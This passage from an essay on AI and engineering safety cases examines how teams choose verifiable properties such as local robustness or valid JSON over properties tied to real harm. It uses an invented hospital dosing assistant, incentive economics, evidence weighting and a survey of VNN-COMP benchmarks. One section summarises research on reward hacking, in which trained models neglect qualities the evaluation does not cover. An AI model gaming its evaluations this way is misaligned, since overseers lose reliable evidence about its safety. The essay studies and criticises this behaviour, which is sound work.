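# Choosing safety properties because they can be checked rather than because they matter

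## What a verified property says about safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and some developers of the most capable AI models now include safety cases in their safety policies. Whoever writes a safety case has to decide which statements about the system to prove or test. A statement is checkable if existing tools can settle it within the project's budget. The statements that are not checkable are often the ones most closely tied to the harm. Selection by checkability is the habit of choosing properties for a safety argument because tools can check them, regardless of their bearing on the harm.

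In a joke that O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, traced to a 1924 Boston newspaper, a man looks for lost money well away from where he dropped it because the light is better there. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan introduced the story to writing on scientific method in 1964 as "the principle of the drunkard's search", using a drunkard, a lamp and a house key. Unlike the man, who knows he has found nothing, a team that verifies an easy property has a real proof, and this difference matters for safety cases.

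### Hazards, claims, properties and verifiers

A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, give the example of a warehouse robot that might hit an obstacle, fall down the stairs or drop something valuable. The definition includes the surroundings because a robot can kill someone even when all its components work as designed, if it has no way to stop early for a moving obstacle.

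A safety case sets out to establish claims, typically of the form "System S is free of hazard H". Proofs, test results and inspection reports are evidence, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. People leave out the argument surprisingly often. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence without any argument. A reader can see that somebody ran tests but not why those tests should settle the claim. In established practice, engineers first identify the hazards, assess the risk of each and set an acceptable level, and the safety case then reflects that work. A safety case without that work risks becoming what the field calls "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

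A property, or specification, is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that can be true or false. A verifier is a tool or procedure that decides whether the system satisfies the property, by proof or by test. For proofs, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual arrangement: the verifier takes a description of the system, a description of its environment and the property, and returns either a proof or a counterexample. A neural network is a program that emerges from training on examples, without a person writing out its rules, and for these Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the question a standard form:

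for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

Here f is the network, P is a condition on the input, and Q is the postcondition, a formal statement of what must hold when the computation finishes. Both conditions are usually linear bounds, such as a number lying between two others. The verifier searches for an x that meets P but breaks Q. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every input that meets P, including the vast majority that nobody will ever try. People value such proofs because testing alone cannot provide this coverage.

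The term "safety property" causes confusion because computer scientists, following Leslie Lamport, use it for any statement that something bad will never happen. Gleirscher and Kugele discuss this usage alongside the engineer's. In Lamport's sense, the bad thing can be anything the person writing the property chooses, so "The program never prints a malformed date" is a safety property even if a malformed date would not hurt anyone.

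### Local robustness and format constraints

Two kinds of property come up again and again in this subject. Local robustness concerns classifiers, systems that assign a label to an input. For a given input x₀ and a radius ε, a classifier f is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x₀).

The double bars stand for the distance between two inputs. For images, a common measure is the largest change in any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the classifier has to give the same label to every picture made from x₀ by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.01. Interest in the property grew because researchers had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could change the label that even very accurate networks gave it. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a car's vision unit that fails to recognise pedestrians.

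The formula checks only whether the classifier gives nearby inputs the same label as x₀, so a classifier that labels x₀ wrongly can still be robust there. A classifier that labels every photograph "aspirin" is locally robust at every photograph for every ε. Definitions vary. Seshia and colleagues allow a version that uses the correct label at x₀, which rules out the aspirin classifier, while Cordeiro and colleagues bound the change in the network's numerical output. Under any of these definitions, the guarantee covers only a small ball of inputs around each chosen example. A photograph of the same object from the other side, or under a yellow lamp, differs by far more than a hundredth in thousands of pixels. Ideally the specification would cover all the inputs the network will receive in use, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so people who write specifications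 approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

For this reason Cordeiro and colleagues class local robustness as a geometric property, one that depends on distances between data points and not on what the data mean. They contrast it with properties that do depend on meaning, such as those in ACAS Xu, a benchmark built on a neural network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The engineers who designed the avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. One is that if an intruding aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards one's own, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". This property is clearly about preventing a collision, and it can also be checked with the same verifiers that handle robustness, because it translates into intervals on five input measurements and a constraint on the output.

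A format constraint is a rule about the form of an output, such as a word limit, and does not cover whether the content is correct. The usual example is a requirement that the output be valid JSON, a notation for data in which named fields hold values so that another program can read them. Both {"dose_mg": 5} and {"dose_mg": 5000} are valid JSON. A short program can check whether a text is valid, and a developer who blocks every text that fails ensures that the system outputs only valid JSON.

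### From the specification to the world

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a scheme that locates the distance between a checked property and a harm. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in 1997, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, takes its definitions from their paper. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true. A domain assumption, W, describes the world as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification, S, is also a wish, but one that a builder can implement directly. The three belong together in one formula:

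W, S ⊢ R,

which one reads as "from W and S together, R follows". Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it with a traffic light. S is that the two crossing directions never show green at once. R is that crossing traffic does not collide. One cannot get from S to R without a W, roughly that drivers obey the lights and that their cars work.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) shows the reasoning in more detail with a turnstile at a zoo. The controlling computer receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway point. It can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. The first requirement, R, is that entries never exceed payments. A programmer cannot implement R directly, because the computer receives no signal when somebody enters. Two facts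 about the turnstile relate entries to the signals the computer receives and sends: pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Let the specification, S, be that the computer keeps the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. The first fact means that entries cannot exceed pushes. S and the second fact mean that pushes cannot exceed coins, so long as the lock closes before the next visitor arrives. Entries therefore cannot exceed coins, as R requires.

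Godfrey and colleagues move the turnstile example to a park and add an easily forgotten assumption: the fence is too high to jump and too deep to burrow under. If a child climbs over it, the software still meets the specification S, but the requirement R is false.

A verifier shows that the system satisfies its specification, S. Showing that it meets the requirement, R, also takes a logical argument that R follows from S and the assumptions about the world, W, and evidence that W is true. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things about a model of the world from showing by observation that the model is correct. They use Jackson's example of an airliner that overran a runway. The requirement was that the pilot could engage reverse thrust exactly when the aircraft was moving on the runway. The developers assumed that the aircraft moves on the runway exactly when its wheels turn, and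 that the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn. The specification allowed reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrived. The requirement follows logically from the specification and these assumptions, but the first assumption was false. The runway was wet and the wheels slid without turning, so the avionics blocked the pilot's command. A proof that the software satisfied S would have been sound, but it would not have prevented the overrun.

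In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde uses the term "expectations" for assumptions about people. They prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as a driver pressing the accelerator when they want to start. Meeting them may require separate measures, such as a documented procedure for people to follow. Assumptions of every kind also tend to go out of date as the world changes, and a proof of S does not show when this has happened.

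### An invented case: the dosing assistant

A nurse using a hypothetical hospital dosing assistant photographs a tablet and opens the patient's record. An image classifier labels the tablet with a drug name and strength. A language model uses that label and the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines to write a recommended dose as JSON. The ward's dispensing software reads the JSON and displays the dose, and the nurse gives it.

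The assistant's safety case contains two proofs. The first shows that every output is valid JSON with the required fields, and the second shows that the pill-image classifier is locally robust, within some ε, at each photograph in a reference set. Both proofs are correct, but neither rules out the main hazard on the ward, which is a well-formed output with the wrong dose, such as 50 mg for a patient who should have 5 mg.

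Let R be the claim that no patient is harmed by a dose the assistant recommends, and let S be the two proved properties. For R to follow, W would have to include that the nurse's photograph lies within ε of a reference photograph of the same kind of tablet, that the record is up to date, and that the nurse gives the dose on the screen. One could investigate each of these, though the first is almost certainly false. Even if all three hold, the argument still needs two more premises: that the classifier labels each reference photograph correctly, and that the number in the dose field is correct when the drug and the record are right.

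Neither premise can go into W, which describes the world outside the system, because both describe what the system does. They belong in S, where somebody would have to check them. The team can easily check the labels, since it knows which tablet each reference photograph shows, but checking the doses is not easy. A safety case that doesn't address whether the doses are correct has assumed nearly all of its conclusion. A valid argument can still have this flaw, because anyone can make W, S ⊢ R valid by adding the premise "if S, then R", even if that premise is absurd.

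The team might reply that a pharmacist reviews every dose before it reaches the patient. That is a legitimate assumption, an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, and it could repair the argument. But the patient's safety would then depend on the pharmacist, so the case would need evidence of how often pharmacists catch plausible-looking errors on a busy ward, and the proof about JSON provides almost none.

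The team had a reason for stopping where it did. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification of a task in which a network imitates human perception, and no formula captures what a photograph of a particular tablet looks like. They recommend specifying the system as a whole, because one can often state its goal precisely. For automatic emergency braking, the goal is to keep the distance to any obstacle above a minimum while the car moves. The ward's equivalent would be a statement about doses and patients, which is harder to write because the right dose is partly a matter of clinical judgement.

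### When a checkable property is the wrong one

Proving that messages are valid JSON can still be worthwhile. If the dispensing software keeps displaying the previous patient's dose when it receives a message it cannot read, that is a serious hazard. A proof that every message is valid JSON with the required fields removes this hazard, assuming the software reads valid messages correctly. In this case, it is an advantage that the property is easy to check.

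The robustness proof addresses a small part of a different hazard, the misidentified tablet. It shows that slight camera noise will not change the label the classifier gives a reference photograph. It does not cover tablets that look alike, worn markings, bad lighting or drugs the classifier was not trained on. It also treats all label changes as equal, although confusing two brands of the same drug may do no harm and confusing a blood thinner with a vitamin may kill. A safety case that uses the proof only to claim that noise below ε does not change the labels on these photographs lets a reader see how much remains unproven. Using it to claim that the classifier does not misidentify tablets would overstate the result.

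The JSON proof covers no part of the hazard that the assistant recommends wrong doses. A safety case that cites the proof as evidence against that hazard is using valid JSON as a proxy, a property checked in place of one that is harder to check, without an argument connecting the two. Selection by checkability goes wrong when it makes this unargued substitution or, less seriously, when the case presents a partial result as a whole one. Engineers often use proxies, and doing so is not in itself a fault. A team that had compared its proxy with actual dosing errors, and reported how well it predicted them, would have given readers evidence to weigh.

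## Why the choice drifts, and what that does to the argument

The team behind the dosing assistant stopped at two proofs because the right dose is hard to specify. That difficulty explains why the team began with the easy properties, but not why hard properties so often stay unexamined once the easy ones are done, even among people who know which matter more. Part of the explanation comes from the economics of employment and does not require anyone to be careless or dishonest.

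### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether to tie teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. Reformers supported this because they expected it to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The usual models of incentives gave each worker a single task, so they could represent the reformers' argument but not the opponents'.

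In a model with two tasks, an assurance engineer can prove properties that her tools handle, which her employer can count, or investigate whether the assistant's doses are right, which produces nothing the employer can count. She puts effort m into the measured task and u into the unmeasured one. The employer gains B(m, u) from her work but observes only m, with some error. Her pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus of a for each unit of measured output. Her cost of effort, C(m + u), depends only on how much she works in total. She is content to work up to some amount, say 40 hours a week, without any bonus.

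If a is zero, she works her 40 hours and does not mind how she divides them, so she will follow an instruction to spend, for example, 15 hours on proofs and 25 on doses. Once the employer introduces a bonus, each hour she moves from doses to proofs earns her more and takes no more effort, because the total is still 40. She therefore moves all of them, which leaves u = 0, and any extra hours she works because of the bonus also go to proofs.

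Whether this hurts the employer depends on B's form. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero if the unmeasured task is indispensable, meaning that B(m, 0) = 0 for every m.

Few real tasks are such perfect substitutes. In the more general version, where the second task is still unmeasurable but the worker always does some of it, the best bonus has the same sign as

B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu).

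B_m and B_u are how much the employer gains from a little more measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work the engineer gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If the tasks compete for her energy, the fraction is positive, and the whole expression can fall below zero. The employer would then do best to discourage the measured task, even though it is useful. If doing one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative, and a bonus for proofs increases work on both. Much of the disagreement about tractable properties is about whether this fraction is positive or negative.

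Holmstrom and Milgrom point to several facts that fit the model. Contracts for remodelling a home seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. They also cite Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronics firms, in which the best predictor of employing sales staff, rather than using independent representatives, was that managers found individual sales hard to measure. None of this evidence concerns safety engineers, so applying the model to them is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Researchers have also looked in the laboratory for the streetlight effect, a related tendency to favour whatever is easy to observe.

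### Assurance teams, tool builders and regulators

An assurance team is measured on producing proofs and tests that pass, not on finding out whether those passes have anything to do with the harm. Meeting a release date can reward the measured work just as well as money can. An engineer who spends a week discovering that nobody knows how often the assistant overlooks kidney disease has nothing to add to the list of verified properties, and may have found a reason to delay the release.

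Confirmation bias also contributes to this drift. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call it a natural concern because the people who write a safety case are arguing in support of the system. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually review the work only occasionally and mostly near the end, after the team has chosen its properties and spent its budget.

Standards limit this freedom in some industries. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, which can define how much rigour a given level of risk requires. The paper notes that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no such standard, so developers must decide themselves how much assurance is enough. One would expect the drift to be stronger in frontier AI, because no outside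 standard sets a minimum for the unmeasured task.

Since 2020, people who build verifiers have had a competition, VNN-COMP, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes as a forum for tool authors to compare progress. Comparing tools requires common problems in a common notation. Local robustness suits this well because it has the same form for every classifier, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls it the most widely studied property. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, a standard format for writing such properties, deals with one network at a time, so it can't express a property that spans several. In the dosing assistant, a property connecting the tablet in the photograph to the dose on the screen would span two networks, the pill classifier and the language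 model. When a hospital team buys a verifier, the properties the team can check are already limited by what earlier tool builders had reason to support.

Regulators need rules that inspectors can apply in the same way to every firm. This is easy with a rule that outputs must have a valid format, but a rule that doses must be right leads to arguments about clinical judgement. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, think safety benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, risk repeating what happened with measures of algorithmic fairness. Those measures often succeeded because they suited scholars, businesses, advocates and the media, but they confined the debate to narrow technical terms and missed basic questions of justice. If a regulator adopts a similarly narrow safety benchmark, firms have a legal reason to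 put their effort into meeting it.

The system under test can behave like the engineer with the bonus, because training adjusts a model towards whatever its developers score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to this setting. If the developer gives each kind of quality i a weight of w_i, the trained system behaves as though the weight were λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i when the evaluation covers i, and (1 − λ)w_i when it does not. The term r_i is the reward the evaluation attaches to i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the developer's real aim. With λ at one half, every uncovered quality counts for half of what it should. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered qualities never get more effort than the developer would want, and typically get less.

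They also prove that coverage shrinks as a system gains tools, such as a search engine or a database it can write to. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 55 things to check and twenty give at least 210. The covered share tends to zero unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

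Both results depend on how the model represents effort. The main proof fixes total effort and lets each kind of quality depend only on the effort devoted to it, so work on one quality can never make another easier to achieve. That may be reasonable for a trained model with limited computation per answer. But for a team of engineers, it rules out by assumption the main argument for starting with easy properties, which is that work on them helps with the others.

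### The case for tractable properties first

That argument is strong, partly because testing can establish so little by itself. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures have to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it survives another n hours is only about 50%. Testing to the required level would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Engineers get round this by having some confidence in the system before they test it. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, n hours without failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will pass without a critical failure. Proof that software meets its specification has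 long been one source of that earlier confidence, so a narrow proof can make every later hour of testing stronger evidence of safety.

Checking easy properties also removes real faults, including some that sound trivial. The JSON proof stops the ward's screen from showing the previous patient's dose. Engineers who check aircraft software look for unreachable code, such as debugging routines that someone switched off before release. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that experience has shown this check matters, because a fault can make the dead code reachable, with unpredictable results.

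Writing a formal property also forces a team to say exactly what it is claiming. "The classifier is reliable" can mean almost anything, but once the team has written "for every image within ε of a reference photograph", a nurse can see that the property doesn't cover her own photographs, which are taken under a yellow lamp. Finding this out takes an afternoon and may be more useful than the proof.

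The verifiers that handle robustness also check the collision-avoidance properties of ACAS Xu, and they might not exist if researchers had waited until someone could formally define a pedestrian. Even the easier cases are still difficult. Complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

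If these reasons hold, easy proofs reduce the effort that the harder work takes, and the fraction in the multitask model shrinks or turns negative. Even if the tasks do compete, an employer can separate them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two workers divide a set of tasks unequally, one should take all the tasks that are easiest to monitor and the other all the hardest, with stronger bonuses for the first worker. An employer could apply this by giving a proof team targets and a hazard team fixed pay. This leaves open who connects the proofs to the hazards, a job that needs both kinds of knowledge and is itself hard to measure.

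The case holds only if the claim stays as narrow as the proof. Bloomfield and Rushby build this into their method by dividing each use of evidence into two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", such as that testing reached a certain coverage. A second step, with its own justification, moves from that claim to one about "something useful", such as that the code has no unreachable parts. They quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who held that whether a specification does anything useful is not a mathematical question. Researchers who hope to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs disagree with their critics about how far anyone can take that second step.

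A team that meets the condition can still make a useful claim. Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a very strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk, and a weaker one, that the probability of a given amount of damage is below some limit. Developers may be more confident in the weaker claim, and decision-makers may find it more useful. The problem arises when a team has evidence for the weak claim but states the strong one on the cover. This can happen through ordinary editing. "The label does not change under noise below ε at these reference photographs" becomes "the classifier is robust" in the summary and "image recognition: verified" on the slide for the hospital board.

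A research field can work on the easy properties first and take twenty years to reach the hard ones, but a hospital can't postpone the hard ones, because its patients face every hazard from the day it switches on the dosing assistant.

### Coverage

The calculations from here on use invented numbers and don't describe any real product. They show the direction and rough size of an effect.

Suppose that without any proofs the dosing assistant would harm 60 patients per 100,000 prescriptions, from four separate causes. One is missed patient context, where the language model fails to account for something in the record, such as failing kidneys. Another is over-reliance, where staff give a dose they would have questioned if a colleague had suggested it.

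| Cause of harm | Harms per 100,000 prescriptions | After both proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | 5 | 0 |
| Slightly perturbed images | 1 | 0 |
| Missed patient context | 40 | 40 |
| Staff over-reliance | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 60 | 54 |

The table favors the proofs by assuming that the dispensing software reads every valid message correctly and that the robustness proof covers all the perturbed images that matter. Even so, the two proofs remove 6 of the 60 harms. The team can still accurately report that 100% of the properties are verified, because the percentage covers only the properties somebody chose to write down. If the team split the JSON property into ten smaller ones, it could report eleven out of eleven without making the ward any safer.

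When an argument divides into separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in the whole by multiplying the confidence in each part by that part's share of the risk, then adding the results. With full confidence in the two proved parts and no evidence about the other two, the total is 10%, whereas an unweighted average over the four hazards would be 50%. The 10% should then be reduced to account for doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete, and the reduction should be large because the team drew up the list by asking what its tools could check.

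The effort spent on the proofs could have gone into reducing missed context instead. By the same weights, a 15% reduction would remove 6 harms, as many as both proofs together, though the evidence would be before-and-after figures from a trial rather than a theorem. The proofs could also push the harms from over-reliance above 14. If nurses stop seeing garbled messages, or hear that the assistant is "verified", they may check its doses less often, and 6 extra harms from that cause would cancel the proofs' entire gain.

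Yu and colleagues apply a similar correction to real benchmark results. They multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of harmful request by how common such requests are in logs of real conversations. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. The scores are close, but the hateful requests were nearly three times as common, so the estimated exposure is about 7 failures per 100,000 queries, compared with about 1 for self-harm. This corrects only for frequency. A full calculation would also weight severity, since one bad answer about self-harm could easily do more damage than seven hateful or toxic ones.

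### Weight of evidence

A property can be relevant to a hazard and still say little about whether a design is safe, because unsafe designs have it too. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how well a piece of evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. I. J. Good's measure, which goes back to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing in the Second World War, uses the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | not the claim).

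Multiplying the odds of the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. (Good took the logarithm, so that useless evidence scores zero.)

Suppose a reviewer thinks a design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The team shows that the design has a property found in 95% of safe designs and 90% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the reviewer's confidence that the design is safe rises from 50% to about 51%. A property found in 80% of safe designs and 20% of unsafe ones has a ratio of 4 and would raise that confidence from 50% to 80%. The second property is much stronger evidence, even though fewer safe designs have it. The team would need about 26 independent properties like the first to match it.

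They would have to be truly independent, and properties chosen for the same tool seldom are. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. After one batch of successful tests, another success is expected, so it adds little. They recommend looking for a different sort of evidence, such as analysis of the code.

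Failing the weak check is more informative than passing it. Only 5% of safe designs lack the property, against 10% of unsafe ones, so a failure lowers the reviewer's confidence that a design is safe from 50% to 33%. This fits the case for tractable properties, since an easy check can be a good way to find problems even when passing it is poor evidence of safety.

Easy properties tend towards low ratios because developers can bring them about directly. A filter that blocks invalid JSON makes a good dosing model and a terrible one both pass every time, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the proof gives a reviewer no evidence about the doses. Training can also lower the ratio for better properties. If the team trains every candidate design until it does well on the 80/20 property, the pass rates might rise to 95% for safe designs and 80% for unsafe ones. Passing would then raise the probability that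 a design is safe from 50% to only 54%. Training towards a check makes it less useful as evidence, which is how the problem Wang and Huang describe affects the safety case.

Teams rarely know pass rates like these, and many practitioners distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend numerical estimates in most cases either, but they find it useful to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. In their example, a team relies on a test oracle, the procedure that judges whether each test result is correct, and offers as evidence that the oracle did well on the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed a little since then, and the oracle could have the same record even if it were unsound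 for the new version, because that record gives no information about the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without further information, the evidence has no value.

### Selection

A reader of a safety case sees the properties the team reports, and their value as evidence depends on how the team chose them. Suppose a team could check ten independent properties, each of which holds with probability 0.6 if the design is safe and 0.4 if it is not. The team names three in advance, checks them, and all three pass. The likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4, which raises a reviewer's probability that the design is safe from 50% to 77%.

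Now suppose the team tries all ten and writes "we can show three that pass". The reader learns only that at least three of the ten held. That happens 98.8% of the time with safe designs and 83.3% of the time with unsafe ones, so the ratio is about 1.19, and confidence rises to 54%. With twenty properties to try, almost any team could find three that pass, and the ratio would be 1.004.

The missing results could change the conclusion. If the team reported all ten results, and exactly three had passed and seven had failed, the ratio would be about 0.2 and the reviewer's confidence would drop to 16%, even though the three proofs are the same in every version.

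Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the general problem with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. Fuselages had 1.73 holes per square foot and engines 1.11, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the counts covered only planes that had survived. Planes could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still get home, whereas those with badly damaged engines had not returned. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the engines.

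This loss comes from choosing properties by their results. A team that picks three properties because its tool can handle them, before it knows whether they hold, still gets the full 3.4, if the properties discriminate as well as these do. In practice the two ways of choosing are hard to separate, because engineers learn what a verifier can handle by running it. Some runs end in a proof, some in a counterexample and some in a timeout, and engineers can easily come to count only the proved properties as the ones that "work with the tool". Repairing the system after a counterexample and checking the property again is different, and is good engineering. The report should include that property and the fact that it failed at first.

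### What a sound proof changes

If a proof is sound, the property holds for every input, including those never tested. How much assurance this adds to a passed test depends on the property.

Suppose the reviewer again starts at even odds, but the team has only a test, which wrongly passes 10% of the designs that lack the property. For the 95/90 property, passing the test raises confidence to 51.2%, and a flawless proof would raise it to 51.4%. For the 80/20 property, the test raises it to about 75% and a proof to 80%. Months of work on a proof would therefore add about five percentage points for the 80/20 property, but only a fraction of a point for the 95/90 property. The property that tools can handle may well be the one for which certainty is least useful.

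Making the proofs more certain would not improve coverage either. The 54 remaining harms come from causes that neither proof covers, so the table would be the same however rigorous the proofs were. In the selection example, 0.6 and 0.4 are the chances that a property really holds, so the figure of 1.19 already assumes three perfect proofs, and an independent expert who rechecked them would have no reason to change it.

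The same limit appears in arguments where every part has to hold. Barrett and colleagues looked at a small fragment of a safety case with seven components, which they treated as independent. They needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. A team that is 90% confident in each component would be only 48% confident in the conclusion. Proving one component beyond all doubt would raise that to just 53%, because the other six would still be at 90%.

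## Surveys of what gets checked

The dosing assistant is a made-up example, so it can show how a team might settle for easy properties but not how often real teams do. Two fields keep good records of what people check. In neural network verification, the annual VNN-COMP competition publishes every property that entrants try to prove. In the testing of general-purpose AI models, researchers have catalogued hundreds of safety benchmarks and, in one project, sorted nearly 200,000 individual questions.

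### What verifiers compete on

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the competition scores tools and chooses benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a real counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The tool teams vote on the proposed benchmarks. Those with votes from at least half the teams form the regular track, and any others with at least one vote go into an extended track, which is scored separately. In 2025 there were 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones.

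Kaulen and colleagues describe the benchmarks one at a time and do not sort them by property, so the count below was made for this report.

| Property | Regular | Extended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or detection stays the same near a known input | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Output stays in an expected range or moves in an expected direction | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Physical or safety constraint on a system | 2 | 2 | 4 |
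| Problem built to test the verifiers themselves | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No description yet | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 25 |

Of the 22 benchmarks with a description, ten check local robustness or a closely related property. Seven allow slight changes to an image's pixels. The other three allow a small camera movement, a change in the slant of a handwritten digit, or a rewording of a sentence. A few benchmarks could go in a different row. One, about a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, combines robustness with properties about the direction and range of the prediction. One of the verifier tests consists of harder versions of old problems, mostly from image classification.

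Robustness looks more dominant when we count individual problems instead of benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,618 problems for the following year. The ten robustness benchmarks contain 2,167 of them, or 60%, and the four with physical or safety constraints contain 347, just under 10%. But the scoring gives every benchmark equal weight, however many problems it contains, so the count by benchmark better shows what tool builders have reason to work on.

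There is little sign that the vote favoured robustness. Robustness benchmarks made up 6 of the 16 in the regular track and 4 of the 9 in the extended one. Many of the extended benchmarks had awkward networks, including one with 138 million parameters and a power-grid model with many sines and cosines. By 2026, seven of the nine had moved to the regular track.

The language for writing properties may have been a harder limit to remove. Ladner and colleagues say the first version of VNN-LIB was not expressive enough. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can describe several networks at once, which removes the restriction that Cordeiro and colleagues complained about. All 24 regular benchmarks that year came in both versions. Four benchmarks existed only in the new version, and all four were in the extended track. Tools that encountered an unfamiliar construct in a 2.0 file usually used the 1.0 file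 instead, but these four benchmarks had no 1.0 file. Teams may therefore have voted for benchmarks their tools could already read. Four is a small number, though, and Ladner and colleagues do not report why teams voted as they did.

### Fitting the problem to the verifier

Some of the people who proposed benchmarks say what they changed to suit the verifiers. NN4Sys covers networks that do jobs inside computer systems, such as predicting where a database stores a record. The real design for that job is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction decides which network runs next. Verifiers did not support selecting networks this way, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. They write that they tailored both the networks and the specifications to the competition. A proof about the single network does not apply to the tree that a database would use.

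Vision transformers are common in image recognition but hard to verify. For the vision transformer benchmark, the proposers cut the models to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to analyse. The resulting networks label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For the benchmark based on YOLO, a well-known system for finding objects in pictures, the proposers replaced the main body of the network with a much smaller one. The property to be verified is that at least one box still identifies the same object when the image changes slightly. As described, this property does not rule out extra boxes where there is no object.

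Even when a property reflects a physical limit, its numbers can be chosen to suit the tools. The ml4acopf benchmark uses a neural network that predicts how to run a power grid cheaply, and its properties include limits on the power flowing through each line. The proposers chose the size of the disturbance and the permitted violation by testing whether a standard search could easily find a counterexample. They note that the disturbance does not exactly match physical laws. A grid engineer would presumably start from how much overload a line can take.

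The vision transformer team also removed problems that a standard attack could break or a simple method could prove. This makes sense in a contest, because such problems do not separate good tools from bad ones. But it means the share of properties proved can't be used to estimate how robust these networks are.

These statements are the most direct evidence in the competition reports that verification tools influence which properties get checked. The NN4Sys and ml4acopf benchmarks began with real applications, and the verifiers' limits then influenced the network, the property or the threshold.

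### Harmful medical advice as a box of numbers

Marco Casadio and three co-authors proposed the safeNLP benchmark to bring verification of language systems closer to real harms. Earlier work had mostly used film reviews, which have no obvious connection to safety. Casadio and his co-authors chose two datasets that do, one about people asking whether they are talking to a robot and the other about harmful advice from medical chatbots.

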